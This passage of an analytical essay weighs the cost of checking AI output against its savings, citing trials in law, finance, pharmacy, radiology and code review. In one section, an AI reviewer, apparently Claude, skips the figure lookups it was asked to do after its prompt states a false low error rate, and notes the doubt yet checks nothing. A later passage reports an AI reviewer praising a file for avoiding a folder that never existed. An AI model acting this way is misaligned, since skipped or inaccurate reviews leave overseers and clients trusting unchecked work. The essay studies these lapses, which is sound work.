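However, the claim that litigators don't read their cases weakens the critic's argument. If a lawyer writing a brief unaided reuses old citations without opening them, properly checking an AI's citations is extra work. The comparison would favour AI only because the unaided lawyer had skipped a duty.

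In a comment below the article, a reader who has practised for more than three decades disputes all five points. The reader argues that a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, a problem that textbooks and case indexes don't cause. Even tools that retrieve real documents don't remove the burden, the reader says, because lawyers must also worry about what the AI left out. Neither the critic nor the reader gives any working times, though the critic objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data.

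### What each level of checking costs

Much of this disagreement is about what a lawyer has to check. Suppose a brief with 40 citations takes 40 hours to write unaided, including 15 hours of research. The table uses assumed times for checking each citation: one minute to confirm that the case exists, two more to check its quotations and page numbers, and 15 more to read enough of the decision to see whether it supports the point. All these times are invented, since no published study appears to have measured how long lawyers take to check for each kind of citation error.

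| What the lawyer checks | Total checking time | Checking ratio | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case exists | 40 minutes | 1.7% | 60 times |
| Quotations and page numbers as well | 2 hours | 5% | 20 times |
| Whether each case supports its point as well | 12 hours | 30% | 3.3 times |
| Whether an important case is missing as well | 27 hours | 68% | 1.5 times |

Yuvaraj's definition of checking includes completeness, which puts the lawyer in the last row, where the saving is at most a third even if the AI makes no mistakes. Editing the draft would reduce the saving further. A vendor who thinks checking means looking up citations will expect very large savings.

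Checking also takes longer with newer models, which cite more cases, as Liu and colleagues found. If an AI cited 60 cases where a lawyer would have cited 40, the 12-hour check would take six hours longer.

Court sanctions can make checking worthwhile, even though they don't make it quicker. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-drafted briefs because skipping the check costs them more than doing it. The Colorado penalty described earlier, about $3,100 per error, makes this plausible for checking whether cited cases exist.

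Reading the decisions takes another ten hours, or $3,000 at $300 an hour. Avoided penalties alone would cover that cost only if, in each brief, the lawyer caught on average almost one misrepresented case that a court would otherwise have punished. The better reason to read the decisions is that the client may lose if the brief misrepresents them.

Under the American Bar Association's guidance, how much a lawyer should verify AI work depends on the tool and the task, and prior testing can justify checking less (Williams, 2026). But Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, finds in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers lack the evidence they need to check less. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easily a reviewer would notice them. New York's state bar association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks aren't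 available. A cautious lawyer therefore has to check everything, even when the tool may be reliable enough to need less checking.

### What trials of legal work have measured

The most informative trial tested a task that is almost entirely checking. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask the court for a *default judgment*, which it may win without a hearing. Los Angeles Superior Court receives as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. They found that it should have refused 4% outright, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections in 32%.

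The team then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that judged whether each requirement was met and quoted the passages it relied on, with links to the pages. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant.

Students with the assistant took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49, a saving of 26%, and were right about 94% of the time instead of 88%. Because the AI made them both faster and more accurate, there is no break-even price to calculate.

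| Requirement | Time saved | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the company sued in time | 34% | 78% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 31% | 85% | 92% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 30% | 86% | 95% |
| Sworn declaration | 30% | 97% | 99% |
| Amounts requested match the original complaint | 24% | 90% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 18% | 88% | 93% |
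| Evidence that the person agreed to the debt | 7% | 95% | 98% |

The savings in the bottom two rows were not statistically significant. Evidence of an agreement is in one predictable place, so the AI could save little searching. Establishing the chain of ownership takes reasoning, which students had to do even with the right pages in front of them. The AI saved the most time on requirements where the student would otherwise have looked through many pages for a specific fact.

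Even here, checking the AI's answers took students about three quarters as long as working without them. The saving could be smaller in the court itself, where attorneys already spend only four minutes on a case. Judging by the figures, the students took nearly six minutes per case without AI and a little over four with it. The attorneys may gain accuracy instead, since the students had more time and an explicit checklist.

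The trial also shows that the answer can be different when the alternative is unreviewed AI. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, and the students improved on that by about one percentage point, though the trial was too small to confirm the difference. At 37 seconds per requirement, each extra correct decision took roughly an hour of review. A court might well consider that time worthwhile, since its decisions can lead to someone losing part of their wages.

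Worledge and colleagues also summarise three earlier trials. In 2024, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments and found that GPT-4 saved a lot of time with little or no change in quality. The same year, Nielsen and others had 206 law students work with legal complaints. Highlighting the text with AI cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is probably because highlights take readers straight to the relevant passage, while readers who doubt a summary have to search the text. In 2025, Tan and others tested four practising lawyers on whether datasets' licences allowed a given use. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the researchers did not measure any change in accuracy.

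These results contradict the claim that checking always uses up the savings. They are weaker evidence about checking a litigator's brief, because nearly all the participants were students, most tasks came with the relevant documents attached, and nobody had to find out whether an important case was missing.

### Why omissions cost so much to find

Looking up the cases a brief cites won't reveal the ones it leaves out. To notice that the controlling decision is missing, a lawyer would have to know, without relying on the brief, which decisions belong in it, and lawyers usually learn that by doing the research. Williams therefore argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the AI was supposed to save. Williams cites a New York judge who sees a major problem in AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions from the state's appeals courts.

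Checking the statements in a summary can take much less time than checking for omissions, as summaries of *depositions* (transcripts of witnesses' sworn testimony before a trial) show. The nine transcripts in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) average about 3,760 lines. If a summary makes 30 statements and cites a page and line for each, a lawyer who spends one minute per statement can check them all in half an hour. But to see whether the summary left out something important, the lawyer has to read the transcript, just as they would to write the summary unaided. That takes about two and a half hours at ten words per line and 250 words per minute.

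Farzi and colleagues built a prototype to reduce this work. An AI first lists the important facts in the transcript and where each one appears. The software then shows the lawyer which of these facts the summary lacks, so the lawyer can check them one at a time. But the software can't flag a fact that the AI also left off the list, so the check depends on the list being complete. The paper doesn't report whether the prototype saves time.

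Williams's claim is too strong for tasks where someone has already listed what the document must contain. A default judgment in Los Angeles needs a sworn declaration, and a reviewer with a checklist can quickly see if it is missing. Legal research has no such list, because a useful precedent may turn up in an unexpected area of law.

A firm can also measure how often its AI omits important cases by having lawyers repeat the research for a random sample of briefs, then put that rate into the formula from earlier. Suppose the AI misses an important case in 2% of briefs, repeating the research costs $3,000, and the lawyer finds 80% of the missing cases. Repeating it for every brief is worthwhile only if a missing case costs more than $187,500. For a small contract dispute, the firm would do better to accept the risk, or to spend an hour searching for recent decisions by the court that will hear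 the dispute.

### Financial documents

In finance, the closest evidence comes from *The Checking Problem*, which tested AI on six document tasks that financial firms perform daily. The author ran four models on each task in three set-ups, for 72 configurations. In the first set-up, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source and state its confidence for each answer. The third added a step in which the model checked its own work.

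Of the 72 configurations, 57 got every answer right in at least one run on one case, which is about what a sales demonstration would show. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy across all runs and, where applicable, consistent answers, genuine citations and informative confidence levels.

The paper then estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. With the plain set-up, a person would have to review all of it, because they had no way to tell which answers were riskier. Citations and confidence levels reduced the share to 49%, and errors stayed below 1% on new cases in 17 of 20 configurations. Self-checking reduced the share only slightly further, to 44%, and took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up. With self-checking, errors stayed below 1% in 16 of 20 configurations.

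If GDPval's checking ratio of 27% applied to this work, reviewing 49% of the output instead of all of it would raise the maximum speedup from about 3.6 times to about 7 times. The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because low-confidence answers are likely to take longer to check. The saving also varies by task. When the models summarised real filings, their confidence scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

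The 100% figure for the plain set-up doesn't hold for every task either. The models got every field right when extracting data from fund documents, so after enough clean audits, a firm could leave that work unreviewed even without confidence levels.

| Task | Answers right | What a full check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting 12 fields from a fund document | 100% | Finding each field and comparing it |
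| Screening names against a list of 36 | 98.3% | Comparing the matches, then screening the other names again |
| Summarising a long filing | 96.4% | Looking up each claim, then reading the filing for omissions |
| Assigning a client to a regulatory category | 88.9% | Applying the rule again |
| Comparing several documents | 88.1% | Reading the relevant parts of each |
| Reconciling an account balance | 79.9% | Adding up 15 to 24 transactions again |

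The last column is my reading of the tasks, because the paper had no human reviewers and did not measure checking time. The paper argues that AI pays for itself in field extraction even with full review, but not in work where checking costs nearly as much as deciding. That is reasonable, but the data don't test it.

The weak result on reconciliation comes mostly from one model, which scored 31.9% while the other three scored between 91.7% and 98.6%. A firm could avoid most of the checking by having ordinary software add up the transactions, which would be cheaper than using either an AI or an accountant.

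The study also shows that a reviewer's judgement can be wrong. One of its answer keys put a client in the wrong regulatory category, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake. The data had passed all the automatic checks, and the author found the error only after noticing an implausible result.

For tax work, vendors mostly report how fast the AI is. OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model finished a 50-tab workbook in half the time its predecessor took. This could matter if an accountant is waiting for the result, but it doesn't shorten the review. In GDPval, halving GPT-5's drafting time would raise the maximum speedup only from 3.56 to 3.63.

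No published trial appears to have compared how long auditors or equity analysts take to check AI drafts with how long they take to do the work unaided. In *Counting the Bandages*, a hypothetical analyst takes 90 minutes to write the brief on three companies by hand. As calculated earlier, looking up its nine figures takes 27 minutes, or 30% as long. But an analyst who must also decide whether these are the right figures to include has to read the filings.

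Checking the references in a consulting report can cost a small fraction of the report's price. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a system for enforcing welfare rules. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI. If each lookup cost A$15, checking 200 references would have cost A$3,000, less than 1% of the fee. Confirming that the report's recommendations were sound would have cost far more, because a second team would have had to examine the same welfare system.

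### Cheap and expensive checks in the same document

Checking takes little time when the reviewer can see from the draft where to look and only has to compare two things, as with extracted figures, quotations and whether a cited case exists. It takes much longer when the reviewer has to search for something that isn't in the draft, or form their own opinion before judging the AI's.

One task often produces some results that are quick to check and others that take as long to check as to produce. When an AI screens investors against a list of banned names and reports a match, a compliance officer can confirm it by comparing two entries, but when it reports no match, the officer has to screen the investor again to confirm that. A missed match is also the more dangerous error, since *The Checking Problem* classes it as a regulatory incident and a false match as only an operating cost.

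The same applies to a credit memo. An analyst can compare the interest rate in the draft with the loan agreement in a minute. But to check the conclusion that the borrower will repay, the analyst has to study the borrower's accounts, customers and other debts, which is most of the work of writing the memo.

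## What a person adds after an automated check

Software or a second AI can do many of the quick checks just described. If a firm runs such a check first, the person who reviews the draft has fewer errors to find, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

### Two checks in a row

Suppose an automated check catches a share *a* of the AI's errors and the firm repairs them. The share of outputs still wrong is then *p*·(1 − *a*). If a person catches a share *d₂* of those remaining errors, the net value of adding their review is

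*V* = *p*·(1 − *a*)·*d₂·L* − (1 − *p*·(1 − *a*))·*f·M* − *c*

The net value of human review after an automated check follows the earlier formula, with a lower error rate, *p*(1 − *a*), and a new catch rate, *d₂*. If *d₂* equals the person's usual catch rate, their review is worthwhile only when the AI's original error rate, *p*, is above *p\**/(1 − *a*), where *p\** is the threshold without the check and *a* is the share of errors the check catches. In the contract example, a check that catches 90% of errors raises the threshold from 1.9% to about 19%.

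The table shows how this affects 1,000 clauses from an AI that gets 5% of them wrong. The automated check reduces the error rate to 0.5%, well below 1.9%.

| | Lawyer only | Lawyer after the check, catching 60% of what is left | Lawyer after the check, catching 20% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the lawyer could find | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors corrected by the lawyer | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct clauses spoilt by the lawyer | about 29 | about 30 | about 30 |
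| Net value of the lawyer's review, per clause | +$186 | −$85 | −$105 |

If the lawyer catches only 20% of the errors left after the automated check, their review is worth paying for only when an error that gets through costs more than about $115,000. The threshold calculated earlier, for a 60% catch rate, was $38,000.

The last column can describe the same lawyer as the first. Say 40 of the 50 errors are plain and ten are subtle, and the lawyer catches 70% of the plain ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. If the automated check finds all the plain errors and half the subtle ones, the lawyer catches only 20% of the five that remain. But if the check misses errors because it lacks a fact that the lawyer knows, *d₂* may be higher than the lawyer's usual catch rate.

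I know of little direct evidence on *d₂*, but a small experiment in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) is suggestive. An automated check correctly judged 12 of 29 misleading claims from data-driven articles, and people using it correctly judged 15. If those 15 included all 12 that the check got right, people corrected three of its 17 mistakes, or 18%. They did slightly worse than the check on accurate claims, judging 42 of 45 correctly, while the check judged 44 correctly.

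People may also look less carefully at something that has already passed a check. Students' accounts in *Verified, not generated* (2026) suggest that they relied on a label saying an expert had verified AI-written study materials instead of checking the materials themselves. But they trusted a tutor they knew, and might trust software less.

### When two AIs miss the same errors

A firm could add a second AI check instead of a person, but two AIs can make the same mistakes, just as a person and an AI can. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If the two checkers miss shares *m₁* and *m₂* of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

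*m₁·m₂* + *ρ*·√(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*)·*m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

In tests of 15 open-weight models judging true and false claims, the correlation between the models' errors was about 0.25. At that value, two checks that each miss 10% of errors would both miss 3.25%, compared with 1% if their misses were unrelated. Of the five errors that the first check left in 1,000 clauses, the second would catch about 3.4 instead of 4.5. In the contract example, this would be worth about $34 per clause, enough to justify a second AI check that costs less than that but not the lawyer's $100 check.

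Using models from different developers helps only slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activity another way. Each checker's accuracy mattered more than which developer made it.

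Adding more AIs to an automated check soon stops improving it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Together, the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People also disagree on some of these items, so not all the wrong answers are clear mistakes.

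*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a legal test. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Shared errors may become a larger problem as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. But the overlap varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the problems on one mathematics test were answered incorrectly by every model tested, while each of the 130 questions on a graduate science test was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models.

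A firm can find some errors shared by both models without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "revenue rose" and "revenue did not rise". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The method misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### An AI reviewer that skipped the check

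The catch rate of an automated check also depends on its instructions. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI drafts of the briefs described earlier, which contain nine figures each. The prompt included the same time estimates as before, 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours lost per escaped error, and stated that checking every figure breaks even when 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

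When the prompt gave the true error rate, the AI reviewer mostly followed this arithmetic. At 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of the briefs, and at 10% or more it checked every figure. Lijo then gave it drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, but changed the prompt.

| Error rate stated in the prompt | Briefs with no figure looked up | Briefs that still contained a wrong figure |
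|---|---|---|
| 30% (the truth) | None of 40 | None |
| 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat such claims as unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 17.5% |

With the false 3% figure, the reviewer's catch rate fell from 100% to 25%. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. The reviewer recognised errors as well as before. It corrected the draft all 20 times it looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, and all 16 escaped errors were in briefs where it had not looked at such a line. The warning made little difference. In 26 briefs, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

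The experiment tested one model, whose prompt stated the costs, so it doesn't show how people would respond. But a firm could easily make this mistake by copying a vendor's accuracy claim into its AI reviewer's instructions. Requiring all nine lookups and counting them would be safer. A person who reads the brief afterwards needs to know whether the AI reviewer looked up the figures or approved them without checking.

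A thorough check can also add nothing. When Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 20 briefs without errors, the reviewer looked up every figure and corrected none. Drafting with Haiku and then reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

### False flags

So far, the automated check has flagged only real errors. If it also flags a share *g* of correct outputs, the share of its flags that are real is

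*p·a* / (*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*g*)

A person then has to sort the correct flags from the false ones. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two junior pharmacists in Shanghai did this. Of 213 prescriptions written at their hospital, 62 were inappropriate.

| Who checked | Inappropriate prescriptions caught | Appropriate prescriptions wrongly faulted | Accuracy |
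|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 of 62 | 9 of 151 | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 62 of 62 | 15 of 151 | 93.0% |
| Pharmacist with the AI's flags | 61 of 62 | 5 of 151 | 97.2% |

The pharmacists improved on the AI only by dismissing ten of its 15 false flags. They also dismissed one real flag. None of the 136 prescriptions the AI had not flagged needed a flag, so reading only the 77 flagged ones would have given the same result. Even when reviewing all 213, the pharmacists took 1.12 minutes per prescription with AI, compared with 2.33 without it.

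If only accuracy counts, acting on every flag the AI raised would break even at an error rate of about 9%. When the pharmacists sort the flags, the break-even rate falls to about 3.3%. A person can therefore make an oversensitive check useful at lower error rates without finding any errors it missed.

However, false flags become more common relative to real ones as errors become rarer. The table assumes that the AI's rates stay the same and that people accept a third of the false flags, as the pharmacists did.

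| Prescriptions that are wrong | Real flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Share of flags that are real | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 89 | 53% | 30 |
| 5% | 50 | 94 | 35% | 31 |
| 1% | 10 | 98 | 9% | 33 |

If each accepted flag led to a change, at an error rate of 1% people would correct at most ten prescriptions and spoil 33 correct ones. They would probably become more sceptical once most flags were false, but they might then dismiss correct flags too. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors override as many as 95% of the safety alerts from older, rule-based systems.

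A better automated check can remove much of the need for a person to sort out false alarms. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a commercial tool for finding left-right mix-ups in radiology reports. Of the 898 reports it flagged, 64% were false alarms. A newer AI tool checked for the same kind of error with 97.4% accuracy.

### Checking flags and searching the rest

In the US food-assistance simulation mentioned earlier, people check what the AI flags and look for errors it missed. From October 2027, states that get 6% or more of food-assistance payments wrong, measured in dollars, will have to pay for part of the benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* compares three ways for 27 jurisdictions to get below that rate.

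| How reviewers choose what to check | Jurisdictions that get below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 of 27 |
| Cases that a statistical model rates as risky | 25 of 27 |
| AI flags first, then risky cases without flags | 26 of 27 |

The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file, that 80% of its flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. At five minutes per flag, reviewers spend about 7.8 minutes for each error they correct. If only 35% of flags were real, they would spend about 18 minutes.

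Reviewers who check only flags can correct at most 64% of the visible errors (80% of 80%). They can't correct errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, they run out of flags before the state reaches the target, but they can close the gap by also searching unflagged cases. In most jurisdictions, this combined method costs much less than searching by risk alone, which costs about seven times as much at the median.

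These savings depend on assumptions that nobody has tested on real case files. The simulation gives reviewers ten minutes to search one part of a case, such as earned income, and a 50% chance of correcting every error in it. That chance seems high for an undisclosed job, which a reviewer can't see in the file either. The reviewer would have to question the applicant or contact an employer.

### What software can check alone, and what it misses

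The case for leaving the check to software is strongest when the text contains everything needed to spot the error. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI on 95,582 radiology reports, of which 4.6% contained a contradiction, a left-right mix-up or another error visible in the wording. The AI identified 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. On a set of 300 faulty reports, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, taking about six seconds per report. Three radiologists found and correctly classified 45% to 67%, taking about a minute per report.

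At those rates, only about one report in 2,000 would still contain such an error after the AI's check. A radiologist who reread every report would need tens of hours to find one more, even if the remaining errors were no harder to spot than the ones the AI caught. That time would be better spent on the scans, because the AI checked only the text and could not detect a tumour that the report never mentioned.

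People also add something on harder medication reviews, where the AI misses a lot. In the study by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists reviewed complex hospital cases containing 91 medication problems. The AI alone found 52% of the problems that could cause serious harm, and pharmacists working with it found 66%. On dosing problems, however, pharmacists found 52% alone and 43% with the AI. The overall differences between pharmacists, AI and the two together were not statistically significant. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

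The clearest evidence that people notice what is missing comes from software development. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines reviews of the files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a project. About 25% of human comments pointed out something missing, compared with 5% of AI comments. The AI comments were more often about formatting. A person and an AI both reviewed 139 proposed changes that included an AI-written file, and in 109 of them (78%) the person raised a valid concern that the AI had missed.

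The researchers gave three AI agents the full projects and compared their reviews with 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Individual agents found between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns, and together they found 6.9%. One agent praised a file for avoiding a certain folder, while a person had pointed out that the folder never existed. However, the test gives AI no credit for valid concerns that people missed. AI reviewers also do much better on ordinary code, where single tools found 20% to 32% of human concerns in one benchmark.

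Many of the concerns the agents missed required knowledge of the project, such as whether a rule was necessary or what the maintainers wanted. People can disagree about such judgements, so a second reader is useful even if neither reader is always right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than those of the best human reviewer (92.3%), but more often raised a significant issue. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey conducted after an AI review trial at AAAI, a large AI conference. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered, 46.6% said the AI had found problems that people would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that people would probably have caught. An editor who used only the AI's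 reviews would therefore miss some valid criticisms and still need someone to reject the AI's mistaken ones.
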